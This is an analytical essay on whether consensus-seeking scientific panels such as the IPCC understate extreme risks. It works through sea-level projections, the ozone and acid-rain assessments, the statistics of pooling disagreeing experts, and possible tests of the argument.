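If the opinions that panels leave out were reassuring as often as alarming, an agreed report would tell readers less than it could, but it wouldn't mislead them in any particular direction. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and a lead author of several IPCC reports, thinks the omissions do have a direction. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, a two-page article in *Science*, argued that seeking consensus draws attention to the expected outcome and away from more extreme ones. Their argument has four steps:

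1. A panel prints what its members can agree on.
2. Members agree least about extreme outcomes that nobody understands well.
3. The panel therefore leaves those outcomes out, or mentions them only in a caveat.
4. Readers take the printed range for the whole range of possibilities.

Oppenheimer and colleagues' main example was the IPCC's 2007 summary, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range came from models that could not represent the rapid changes in ice flow that scientists had recently observed in Greenland and Antarctica. The summary acknowledged that ice sheets might add more, but its main figures did not include this. They also complained, in a passage extracted in Grist, that the summary never mentioned the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

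They saw this as neglect of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model includes the right processes rather than about the values of the numbers in it. Comparing several models may not reveal it. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), a reporter for *IEEE Spectrum*, that some climate models are "cousins" and can share a bias, so they may agree and still all be wrong. The article gave other examples, including carbon-cycle models that left out the carbon stored in frozen ground.

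Oppenheimer and colleagues credited the IPCC's early consensus findings with helping to bring about the UN climate treaty. But they argued that once governments had accepted the basic science, those governments needed to hear about the extremes. They therefore proposed more short reports on particular dangers, written by small groups or even by competing teams, and suggested that full assessments might not be needed more than once a decade.

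### Why scientists might hold back

Oreskes and her co-authors on *Discerning Experts* use the word "univocality" for the need a group feels to speak with one voice. In a 2019 essay for Common Dreams, they explained how it could lead to underestimates. Suppose most scientists think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts the values from 1 to 10, so the panel reports that range.

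All the scientists in this example agree that values from 1 to 10 are possible, but many readers will take the published range to mean that the answer must be between 1 and 10. The few scientists who think it could be 100 don't agree with that. Like the unanimity rule in the imaginary panel of five, this procedure treats both ends of the range alike, so it would also drop an estimate of 0.1. Univocality therefore makes a panel underestimate a danger only when the disputed possibilities are mostly at the high end. This is the case for sea level, because a collapsing ice sheet could add several metres and nothing is likely to subtract as much.

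James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, described a pressure to be cautious that affects scientists even when they work alone. When car manufacturers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer asked Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't immediately think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and e-mails with the relevant scientists. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he attributed this to scientists' reticence. He thought journals more readily accepted papers full of caveats, and that scientists who played down the dangers had an easier time getting funding. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

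These recollections come from one scientist, Hansen, who admitted he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. He also had an interest in believing that his colleagues privately agreed with him.

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues asked why scientists' errors should run in one direction, and proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion. Because alarming conclusions provoke emotion, scientists demand more evidence before accepting them. Fear of being wrong doesn't explain the direction, because it gives as much reason to avoid a low guess as a high one. Nor does staying close to the average opinion, which could be on either side of the truth.

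Brysse and colleagues argued that understatement isn't only a reaction to political attacks, citing the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the idea, although no industry was pressing them to. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues would favour a hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". But the idea was surprising without being alarming, since an impact 66 million years earlier posed no danger to anyone in the 1980s. The case is therefore evidence that scientists resist surprising claims, presumably including surprisingly good news.

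Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and ice sheets. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones. His comment is more direct evidence than the dinosaur example, but it is still one person's impression of what other people thought.

What a sponsor should do depends on which explanation is right. If members want to present a united view, allowing them to publish dissents could recover the missing estimates. If they toned down their own estimates before the first meeting, nobody has a dissent to publish, and the sponsor might learn more by asking each member privately.

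### Two camps and one forecast

A panel can also miss an extreme outcome because of arithmetic, even if every member is frank. Suppose half of a panel expects the sea to rise by 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half expects 1.0 metre, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each half's forecast follows a normal distribution, in which about 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean. A city's sea wall can cope with a rise of up to 1.5 metres, and its planners need to know the probability of a larger rise.

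For the first camp, 1.5 metres is ten standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is practically zero. For the second, it is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is 4.8%. Someone who finds the two camps equally credible should average these probabilities, which gives about 2.4%.

Now suppose the members compromise on a single bell curve by averaging their means and their standard deviations. The new curve has a mean of 0.75 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so 1.5 metres is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean. The panel would tell the city that its wall has about 1 chance in 11,000 of being too low, when the members' combined opinion is about 1 in 42.

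The compromise leaves out the disagreement between the camps. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, shows how much this matters:

total variance = average variance + variance of the means

The average variance within the camps is (0.1² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.05. Each camp's mean is 0.25 metres from the overall mean of 0.75, so the variance of the means is 0.25² = 0.0625. The total variance is 0.1125, for a standard deviation of about 0.34 metres. More than half of the total variance comes from the disagreement between the camps. The compromise curve has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, about a third of what it should be.

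Correcting the variance doesn't completely solve the problem if the panel still publishes one bell curve, because the average of two different bell curves isn't a bell curve.

| What the panel publishes | Chance of more than 1.5 m | Chance of less than 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps' forecasts, weighted equally | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| One bell curve with the full variance | 1.3% | 15% |
| One bell curve with averaged means and standard deviations | 0.009% | 4.0% |

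The last row understates the chance of a small rise as well as a large one. It understates the large one much more because the camp that expects more sea-level rise is also less certain. If that camp had been the more confident one, the row would have understated low outcomes most. The compromise curve also peaks at 0.75 metres, although the first camp thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the sea will rise that far.

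The 2.4% figure is sensitive to the weight and standard deviation assigned to the second camp. A reader who gives that camp only 10% weight would put the chance at about 0.5%. If the camp's standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the equally weighted chance would rise to 5.3%. Such an underestimate of the standard deviation is quite likely, since people's ranges are typically too narrow. Park and Budescu (2023), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, found that combining several people's ranges can reduce this overconfidence, which is another reason to keep both camps' forecasts.

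A panel that settles on "about three-quarters of a metre, give or take 20 centimetres" after a long argument has done much the same thing as averaging standard deviations, which few panels would do on purpose.

### Which steps need evidence

It follows from the variance formula that averaging the camps' means and standard deviations gives too small a variance whenever their forecasts differ in either respect. Evidence is needed to establish whether real panels do anything similar and whether it misleads anyone.

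The argument's first step is that panels print what their members can agree on, which is nearly true by definition when every member has to sign. But members can agree to publish their disagreement, as the American radiation committee did in 1980 when it printed estimates from three different curves. So the need for agreement leads panels to omit extremes only if members feel they must present a single finding.

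Patt (1997) had already tested a version of the argument in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*. He checked whether 38 climate assessments published between 1981 and 1997 discussed a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Of the 14 assessments he classified as seeking agreement, 9 never mentioned it, compared with 5 of the 17 written to advise a particular organisation. The difference remained statistically significant after Patt allowed for each assessment's length and year of publication.

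Patt attributed this to how readers react to very small probabilities. People tend either to dismiss them or to treat them as much larger than they are, which gives a panel that wants to avoid controversy a reason not to discuss them, whereas an adviser working for one client has reason to explain them.

The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because five of the advisory reports on Patt's list have "sea level" in their titles, and it would have been odd for them to ignore the ice sheet. Among reports without those words in their titles, 8 of 12 agreement-seeking reports never mention a collapse, compared with 5 of 12 advisory ones. The difference is still in the direction Patt expected, but with so few reports it could easily be chance.

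The second step is that members agree least about poorly understood extremes. This is plausible because there is little evidence to bring them together, but experts can also agree that they don't know. Hansen quotes Richard Alley, a glaciologist and IPCC lead author, who recalled that many people wanted the IPCC to project faster ice flow, but that the authors refused because they did not know enough to give an answer. If most of the authors shared this view, the drive for consensus was not the reason they left the number out. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* by Susan Solomon, Alley and other IPCC scientists, called several statements in the 2007 article misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk.

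Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the IPCC could have used other methods, such as asking experts individually for their estimates. This is a good criticism of relying on models, but a single author using the same models would have reported the same narrow range. To blame consensus in particular, one would need to show that some members gave up a higher estimate, or that the group was more cautious than its members would have been separately. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious, but say this needs more research.

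The third step doesn't fully follow from the first two. If members can't agree on an extreme outcome, they won't print an agreed probability for it, but they could still print a wide range. In the sea-level example, the first camp's 95% range is about 0.30 to 0.70 metres and the second camp's is about 0.41 to 1.59. The panel could print the overlap, 0.41 to 0.70 metres, or the full span, 0.30 to 1.59, and members might call either one a consensus. If the camps are weighted equally, the overlap has about a 46% chance of containing the true value, and the full span about 97%.

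Consensus can also make the outlook seem worse than it is, by leaving out good news. One of the article's own examples is economic models that omit the possibility that efforts to cut emissions will speed up the development of better technology. This omission would tend to make cutting emissions look more expensive than it is, so the panel may have left out a reason for optimism. In 1976, advisers unanimously backed mass vaccination against swine flu without revealing that several of them thought a pandemic unlikely.

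Some evidence supports the fourth step, that readers take the printed range for the whole range. In *The IPCC sea level numbers*, a post on the blog RealClimate, Stefan (2007) complained that some articles had reported a cut in the IPCC's upper projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and that some had even put the new figure at 43 cm. The lower number looked like good news to people who didn't realise what it left out. In *Response*, their answer to the IPCC scientists, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) argued that readers focus on a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications in the text.

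*Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports an experiment with science undergraduates, which found that ordinary readers use probability words differently from the IPCC. The paper concludes that the IPCC's fixed vocabulary could lead readers to underestimate the chance of very damaging outcomes.

An engineer planning a sea wall, however, has more reason than a journalist or student to read the chapter behind the summary. The press coverage also doesn't show how many officials made the same mistake as the reporters.

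### When caution might be worth it

A panel could also have a good reason to be slow to sound an alarm. Suppose it has to either warn of a danger or stay silent, and it puts the probability of the danger at p. Warning makes sense if

p × (cost of a missed danger) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

A panel that warns only when it is at least 95% sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If a missed danger is instead 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should warn as soon as the probability passes 5%. Brysse and colleagues point out that conventional statistics trains scientists to worry more about claiming an effect that isn't there than about missing one that is. That priority is sensible for a journal, which can publish a correction later, but could be disastrous for a city deciding whether to build a wall.

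False alarms do cause harm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after measuring very high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Brysse and colleagues think the science behind the warning was sound, but the *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A panel that gives a 2.4% chance of disaster will usually see no disaster, and some people will then treat its estimate as a mistake.

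Hansen accepted part of this defence. He thought the IPCC's caution helped make its conclusions authoritative, and wrote that "reticence is fine for IPCC". He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to conduct a separate study explaining the threat from the ice sheets in plain language. Dividing the work this way could preserve the IPCC's authority, but only if readers of the cautious report know that they also need the other one.

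The harm from false alarms is a better reason to be careful in publicising a danger than to print a lower probability than members believe. The warning rule needs the panel's honest estimate of p. The city knows what its wall would cost and what a flood would destroy, so it is better placed than the panel to judge the other two quantities. If the panel reduces p to be cautious, the city can't correct for it, and may add or subtract its own safety margin without knowing that the panel has already applied one.

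## Evidence from sea level, ozone and other assessments

Critics of consensus cite sea level more than any other case. The IPCC has projected it in four assessments since 2001, under broadly the same rules, so readers can compare the ranges with one another, with an earlier draft, and with later observations of sea level and ice.

### Four projections

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that lies below sea level and in many places slopes down inland. Its ice flows towards the coast and begins to float at a boundary called the grounding line. The thicker the ice at this line, the faster it flows out. If the line retreats down the slope it reaches thicker ice, so the sheet loses ice faster and the line retreats further. Floating ice shelves slow the process by holding back the glaciers behind them. Glaciologists have argued since the 1970s about how far and how fast such a retreat could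 go.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm by 2100 | No allowance for unstable flow in West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by the 2090s | Excludes future rapid changes in ice flow |
| 2013 | 28–98 cm by 2100 | Includes some faster flow, but not a collapse, which might add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | Excludes poorly understood processes such as collapsing ice cliffs; a rise of nearly 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" |

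Each range runs from the lowest value in the lowest-emissions scenario to the highest value in the highest-emissions scenario. The starting years differ slightly. Only the last two reports described each scenario's range as "likely" (at least 66%) to contain the true value.

In the IPCC's 2001 *Working Group I* volume, scientists stated that their range for sea-level rise made no allowance for instability in West Antarctica. The range therefore excluded a major loss of ice there before 2100, which they considered "very unlikely", a term that meant a chance of 1% to 10% in that report. Their models implied that West Antarctica would add at most 3 mm a year to sea level over the next thousand years, or 3 metres in all, but they warned that they didn't understand the ice well enough for firm projections.

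Observations soon undermined those models. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out in the article excerpted in Grist that models at the time could not reproduce such a rapid collapse or the way a shelf holds glaciers back.

The IPCC (2007) therefore had to deal with changes in ice flow that scientists could see but not model. The chapter behind the summary's table covers three possibilities. The recent speeding-up might persist unchanged, which would add about 3.5 cm over 110 years. It might fade, which would make the total 2 cm lower. Or it might grow as the planet warmed, which would add 10 to 20 cm to the top of the range. The IPCC could not say how likely any of these was, and used the first for the table. Using the third would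 have raised the highest figure from 59 cm to about 76 cm.

Much of the apparent progress since 2001 came from changes in method. The 2001 ranges extended two standard deviations either side of the average (about 95%), whereas the 2007 ranges covered 90% and ended in the 2090s. A rise of 88 cm had not been ruled out, and the 2007 chapter acknowledges that the two sets of ranges would have been similar if uncertainty had been treated the same way in 2001.

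### Why the 2007 authors gave no number for West Antarctica

To find out why the agreement of 2001 had broken down, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, studied IPCC documents and interviewed people who had worked on the reports. The authors they interviewed agreed that new data were the main reason. The way the IPCC had organised the work also made agreement harder. New teams were writing the report, its new structure scattered the evidence on ice sheets across several chapters, and everyone knew that the public would be watching more closely than before.

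None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Oreskes and Oppenheimer are two of the leading critics of consensus, so they had no motive to play such pressure down. Their interviews are fairly good evidence that nobody bullied people who favored a higher number into silence.

Disagreement was still one of the reasons the authors gave for leaving out a number. The approved summary states that understanding of the processes behind rapid ice flow is limited and that "there is no consensus on their magnitude". But other IPCC teams had printed numbers in similar circumstances. Those working on climate sensitivity (the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) showed the full spread of plausible values, and the working group on impacts gave a range for long-term ice loss, with a stated level of confidence. O'Reilly and colleagues thought the sea-level authors could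 also have published a range and pointed out their own lack of agreement.

Judith Curry, who later co-wrote the Energy Department's climate report, put more of the blame on the 2001 authors. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, a blog post about the 2012 paper, she found no misconduct but thought that the 2001 authors had been overconfident and that the 2007 authors had failed to explain what had changed. If she is right, the 2007 authors deserve some credit for withdrawing a reassurance they could no longer support, but they withdrew it so quietly that many readers came away more reassured than before.

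### How governments changed the caveat

One might suspect that government delegates had weakened the warning. The surviving drafts suggest that they strengthened it.

Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Draft Summary for Policymakers* that projections of sea level rise were smaller than in 2001 "mainly due to improved estimates of ocean heat uptake". They noted that faster ice flow might increase the central estimates by 10% to 25%, which is roughly 3 to 11 cm.

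In the IPCC's *Government Comments on the Final Draft of the SPM*, several governments objected that this was too reassuring. The United States, then under George W. Bush, warned that the ranges "will mislead the primary audience", because the models could not account for faster discharge from the ice sheets. Germany thought it "would not be honest" to cite them without adding that the same models underestimated past sea-level rise. Between 1961 and 2003 the sea rose about 1.8 mm a year, while the models gave 1.2 mm. The European Community, Belgium and the Netherlands also asked for clearer warnings. Australia wanted the extra percentage removed because the science behind it was so limited, but would have kept a statement that faster discharge could add significantly to the rise.

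The heading above the sea-level figures in the approved text of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* specifies that they exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The possible addition was changed to 10 to 20 cm, followed by a statement that larger values "cannot be excluded". The approved text omits the sentence crediting better estimates of ocean heat. Germany got only part of what it wanted, as the final summary does not address its question about whether a large contribution from West Antarctica before 2100 was still "very unlikely".

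At the same session, a finding on another subject was dropped because delegates could not agree on it. The draft stated that the warming influence of human activity was likely at least five times that of changes in the sun. China and Saudi Arabia wanted the comparison deleted. A contact group failed to settle the dispute, and late on the last night the co-chair, Susan Solomon, proposed removing the comparison, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007). Like the passages deleted from later summaries, the sentence concerned responsibility for climate change.

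### The reply in *Science*

Solomon and other IPCC scientists rejected the charge of understatement in a January 2008 letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, in which they pointed to the written qualifications in the summary. They also objected to what they read as a suggestion that the summary had ignored evidence from ancient climates. The summary does include the finding that the sea probably stood 4 to 6 metres higher about 125,000 years ago, when polar temperatures were 3 to 5°C warmer.

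Oppenheimer and colleagues replied that they had made no such suggestion. They added that the IPCC could make up for weak ice-sheet models without doing new research, by encouraging formal surveys of expert judgement and holding workshops on the ice sheets before its next assessment.

The IPCC scientists were right that they had disclosed the gap, and the later interviews support them on the question of pressure. Their critics had the better argument about presentation, because a city official looking for a planning figure could find 59 cm in the table but had to read on to learn that the scientists could not give an upper bound.

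### Higher numbers from other panels

Within two years, other groups of experts had published higher projections. Rahmstorf and Vermeer (2009), in *Ups and downs of sea level projections*, quoted updated estimates of about double the IPCC's from the synthesis report of a climate congress in Copenhagen. A post on RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments since 2007, all of which concluded that sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100. They included one by the Delta Commission, which advised the Dutch government on flood defences, and a report on Antarctic climate by the international Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research.

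Groups also wrote these reports, so writing jointly did not stop experts from publishing a high number. The Delta Commission also fits Patt's suggestion that advisers to a particular client have more reason to discuss extremes.

Many of the papers that projected higher sea level rise used "semi-empirical" models, which extend the past relationship between temperature and sea level into the future without representing the flow of ice. In its 2013 summary, the IPCC noted that these models could project up to about twice as much rise as physical models, but that scientists had reached no consensus on their reliability. It therefore had low confidence in them and left them out of its ranges. Disagreement helped to exclude the higher projections, but there were also scientific reasons to doubt a method that assumes ice sheets will respond to warming as they did in the last century.

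Although the IPCC had kept its rules, its 2013 range was higher than its 2007 one. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) attributes the increase to including faster ice flow and to better modelling of melting ice and the expansion of warming water.

### What later evidence shows about the tail

Benjamin Hamlington and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the rate of sea level rise had doubled from about 2.1 mm a year in 1993 to 4.5 mm in 2023. The 2007 chapter's central estimate for a medium emissions scenario was 3.8 mm a year in the 2090s, with a range of 2.1 to 6.0. The 2023 rate therefore exceeded that central estimate about seventy years early, although, according to the chapter, natural variation could raise or lower the rate in any one decade by about 1 mm a year.

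Antarctica has contributed little to sea level rise so far. Using combined satellite measurements, an international team estimated in 2023 that the whole continent added about 7 mm to sea level between 1992 and 2020, less than a tenth of the total rise. Greenland added nearly twice as much. A 2025 analysis by Wang and colleagues found that Antarctica gained ice between 2021 and 2023 because of unusually heavy snowfall. If the 2007 projections were too low, West Antarctica can't be the main reason yet.

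The debate over high-end sea-level rise has moved to a different mechanism. DeConto and Pollard (2016) observed that earlier ice-sheet models could explain only about a metre of the extra sea level in the warm period 125,000 years ago, much less than the geological evidence indicates. They added meltwater that splits ice shelves apart, and ice cliffs that collapse under their own weight once the shelves are gone. Cliff collapse requires ice about 800 metres thick, standing about 100 metres above the water, according to *Figuring out the most realistic projections for sea-level rise* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). With both processes included, the model projected that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 under very high emissions.

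Later studies have mostly lowered this estimate. Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 results in 2019 and found that, even with collapsing cliffs, the most likely contribution by 2100 was 45 cm. The model could also match past sea levels without cliff collapse, and even the 95th percentiles of their projections for this century were then below 43 cm. In 2021, DeConto's own team published a revised median of 34 cm for very high emissions. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues removed the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier in three computer models, and runaway cliff collapse did not follow this century in any of them.

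Other results are less comforting. Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues projected in 2023 that the sea off West Antarctica will warm about three times as fast this century as in the last, even if countries meet the most ambitious climate targets. Morlighem's team also cautioned that Thwaites could still retreat quickly through other processes. Specialists disagree about how much weight to give the worst cases. When Science Feedback asked several to review an article on collapsing ice cliffs, Mauri Pelto complained that it ignored how unusual the mechanism is today, while Jan Lenaerts considered the article "dire, but mostly correct".

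If the IPCC had raised its main range to match the 2016 study, it would have had to lower it again within about five years. In its 2021 report, it instead left the range alone and mentioned a rise of nearly 2 metres separately, so readers had some warning of the extreme outcome. This looks like a reasonable compromise. But nobody can yet say whether any of these reports assigned the right probability to a collapse, and even a century without one wouldn't settle the question.

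### Acid rain and ozone

In *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) asked whether the ice-sheet case was typical. They used documents and interviews to study how scientists made judgements in assessments of acid rain in the United States, the ozone layer, and West Antarctica from the early 1980s to 2007.

Congress set up a national acid rain assessment program in 1980, which ran for ten years and cost more than $500 million. Its 1987 interim report counted a lake as acidic only if the lake's pH was below 5, although water less acidic than that also harms many fish. Scientists accused the program's director, Laurence Kulp, of playing down the damage in the summary, and he left soon afterwards. The final assessment came out after Congress had written most of the 1990 law that cut the pollution. If the interim report understated the problem, the director's choices seem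 a more likely cause than the need for consensus.

The ozone case is closer to the ice sheet case. From 1974 scientists knew that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences changed its prediction of the eventual global loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, then to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

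The models had covered only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns. Some scientists had worried about such reactions, but most researchers had discounted them years earlier. The assessments generally played down this gap in the models until the ozone hole appeared. A panel that only reported majority opinion would have missed the hole, and so would almost any single author. A signed dissent from one of the worried scientists might have helped.

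In *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, an earlier paper on ozone and ice, O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011) concluded that panels dealt fairly well with doubts about the numbers in their models but sometimes avoided the question of whether the models left something out. Ozone assessors then found ways round the problem, such as projecting the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere, which they understood much better than the ozone loss it would cause. O'Reilly and colleagues saw little comparable progress on West Antarctica.

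In their 2019 essay about the book, Oreskes and her co-authors wrote that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how fast they develop. They also found no reason to doubt that assessments accurately reflect the views of their expert communities. This second finding counts against the argument that consensus is to blame. If a report matches what most experts in the field believe, the understatement began before the panel met, and changing the panel's decision rule would do little to correct it.

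Three cases can't establish a general tendency. If assessments were equally likely to err in either direction, three chosen at random would all understate the danger one time in eight. The book's cases also weren't chosen at random. Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the book, had been writing about the ice sheet as an example of understatement since 2007, and the ozone hole is famous because it surprised scientists. All three cases also concern environmental damage, where the outcomes that experts understand least are often the worst.

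### Projections compared with outcomes

Brysse and colleagues examined a wider set of predictions in their 2013 paper on "least drama" and concluded that scientists, especially the IPCC's working group on physical science, had underestimated at least some important aspects of global warming. They drew partly on a 2007 comparison in *Science* by Stefan Rahmstorf and others, who wrote that IPCC projections had "not exaggerated but may in some respects even have underestimated" the changes, as quoted in Mongabay's *Global warming report released in Paris* (2007). Sea level was rising near the top of the projected range, and Arctic sea ice was disappearing much faster than expected. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found that the ice's September extent had shrunk by 7.8% a decade since 1953, compared with a model average of 2.5%.

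The result of such a comparison depends partly on its timing. Arctic sea ice reached a record low in September 2012, a few months before Brysse and colleagues' paper appeared in print. The decline then slowed. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline over the previous twenty years, and that climate models fairly often produce pauses of this length. A comparison today would still show a large long-term loss, but would give less reason to think modellers had understated it.

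Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues reported in 2025 that the IPCC's second assessment, from the mid-1990s, had projected a sea-level rise of almost 8 cm over the following thirty years, and that the actual rise was about 9 cm. The projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Its estimates of the other contributions combined must therefore have been about 1 cm too high, so the projected total was close partly by luck.

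Temperature forecasts have been even more accurate, and have not been consistently too cautious. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four assessments, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, rising to 14 when the researchers accounted for differences between the emissions and other influences that modellers had assumed and those that occurred. Some of the remaining projections had too much warming and others too little. The IPCC reported in 2007 that its assessments since 1990 had projected warming of 0.15 to 0.3°C a decade up to 2005, and that the actual figure was about 0.2°C.

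The same organisation, using much the same rules, projected temperature well but tended to underestimate ice loss. This suggests that the quality of the models matters more than the need for agreement. The comparison is limited, however, because Hausfather's team tested central projections, while the argument against consensus concerns the extremes. A panel could neglect the extremes and still get the middle of the range right.

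Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues looked for caution in the IPCC's language by counting the calibrated terms in its 2013 volume on physical science. They found that the average level of confidence was "medium" and that the average likelihood term was the equivalent of "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone "remarkably conservative" and attributed it to the IPCC's own guidance, the complexity of the subject and the political debate. But the count can't show whether the IPCC's authors were too cautious, because "medium confidence" was the right term if scientists knew only a moderate amount about most of the questions in the volume. Demonstrating a bias would require checking whether the findings called "likely" turned out to be true much more often than the term implied.

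Florian Jehn and colleagues came closer to testing the treatment of extremes. They counted mentions of different amounts of warming in IPCC reports and compared the counts with the probability of each amount. Warming of 3°C or more received much less attention than its probability seemed to warrant. This may be partly because governments had adopted targets of 1.5 and 2°C and asked for research on them. If so, that part of the gap would remain even if panels abandoned consensus.

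### Errors in the alarming direction

The best-known mistake in the 2007 assessment greatly overstated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. In a chapter on Asia, the working group on impacts wrote that the glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the planet kept warming at the current rate. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Some of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that soon. A regional assessment in 2019 projected that about a third of the ice would disappear by 2100 if global warming stopped at 1.5°C.

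The IPCC expressed regret for the error in January 2010. Government and expert reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors left the date in. *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States*, which circulated that March, described the mistakes in the 2007 report as a handful among hundreds of unchallenged statements and argued that none of them weakened the conclusion that the planet was warming. The argument is fair, and the 2035 date never reached a summary for policymakers. But the episode is evidence against the idea that group authorship reliably filters out alarming claims.

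The Dutch government then asked its environmental assessment agency to check the 2007 report's conclusions about regional impacts. The agency found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. However, it found that the authors had mostly selected negative impacts for the summaries, because they reasoned that policymakers need to know about risks, and had not made this choice clear enough. Statements that were individually correct could therefore have left readers with too gloomy an impression. In the same year, the InterAcademy Council's review of IPCC procedures criticised the impacts group for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

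The physical scientists who declined to give a number for ice flow and the impact researchers who selected bad news worked under the same IPCC procedures, so the rule for approving a text probably doesn't explain why the first group was more cautious. The ice-sheet specialists' models had just failed in public. The impact researchers had to choose from thousands of possible effects, many of them hard to quantify, and may have felt that missing a danger would be worse than overstating one.

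Exaggeration can also come from the literature that panels assess. Dominika Reckova and Zuzana Irsova examined 48 published estimates of climate sensitivity in 2015 and concluded that researchers were more likely to report large ones. Correcting for this lowered the average to between 1.4 and 2.3°C, compared with the IPCC's earlier best estimate of about 3°C. Few climate scientists would accept the corrected figure, since several independent kinds of evidence point to higher values, and the IPCC concluded in 2021 that sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. In 2017, Christian Harlos and colleagues examined over a thousand results from 120 articles on the effects of climate change in the oceans. They found no sign that scientists were withholding weak results, although authors tended to put their larger effects in the abstract.

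### Separating consensus from missing models

Understatement could come from missing models, from scientists' caution in public or from a panel's need for agreement, and readers can't tell which from the finished report. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would need to know what the panel's members believed before they began to negotiate.

The simplest method is to ask each member of a chapter team, before the team discusses its projections, to write down privately a median and a 90% range for sea level in 2100, along with the chance of a rise above 1.5 metres. Someone outside the team would keep the answers sealed until the report came out, then pool them and compare the result with the published range. Members could also submit a signed version for their colleagues to see.

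| Likely cause | Sealed private estimates | Signed estimates | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing models | Low | Low | Low |
| Caution in public | High | Low | Low |
| Need for agreement | High | High | Low |

The first row is harder to confirm than the others, because researchers can tell that the private estimates were too low only after the sea has risen. Real panels would probably show a mixture of the three patterns.

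A survey published in 2014 comes closest to such a comparison. Benjamin Horton and colleagues collected estimates of future sea-level rise from 90 scientists who had recently published on the subject. For very high emissions, their typical likely range for 2100 was 0.7 to 1.2 metres, higher than the IPCC's 2013 range of 0.52 to 0.98. Thirteen of the 90 put the chance of more than 2 metres at 17% or higher. But most respondents had not written the IPCC chapter, and scientists with stronger views may have been more willing to reply. Respondents could also draw on semi-empirical models and personal judgement, which the IPCC had deliberately kept out of its range. The gap could therefore come from the IPCC's standard of evidence rather than its need for agreement.

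An experiment could isolate the effect of the decision rule. A sponsor could give thirty small panels the same studies and randomly assign each panel one of three instructions: agree on one range, agree on a range but allow dissents, or submit individual estimates for someone else to pool. Because all the panels would have the same models, any consistent difference in how they treated extremes would have to come from the instructions. The sponsor should include questions where the poorly understood outcome is a pleasant surprise, such as how quickly the price of solar power might fall. If consensus suppresses every kind of extreme, panels told to agree should understate those outcomes too. If they understate only the frightening ones, "least drama" would be the better explanation.

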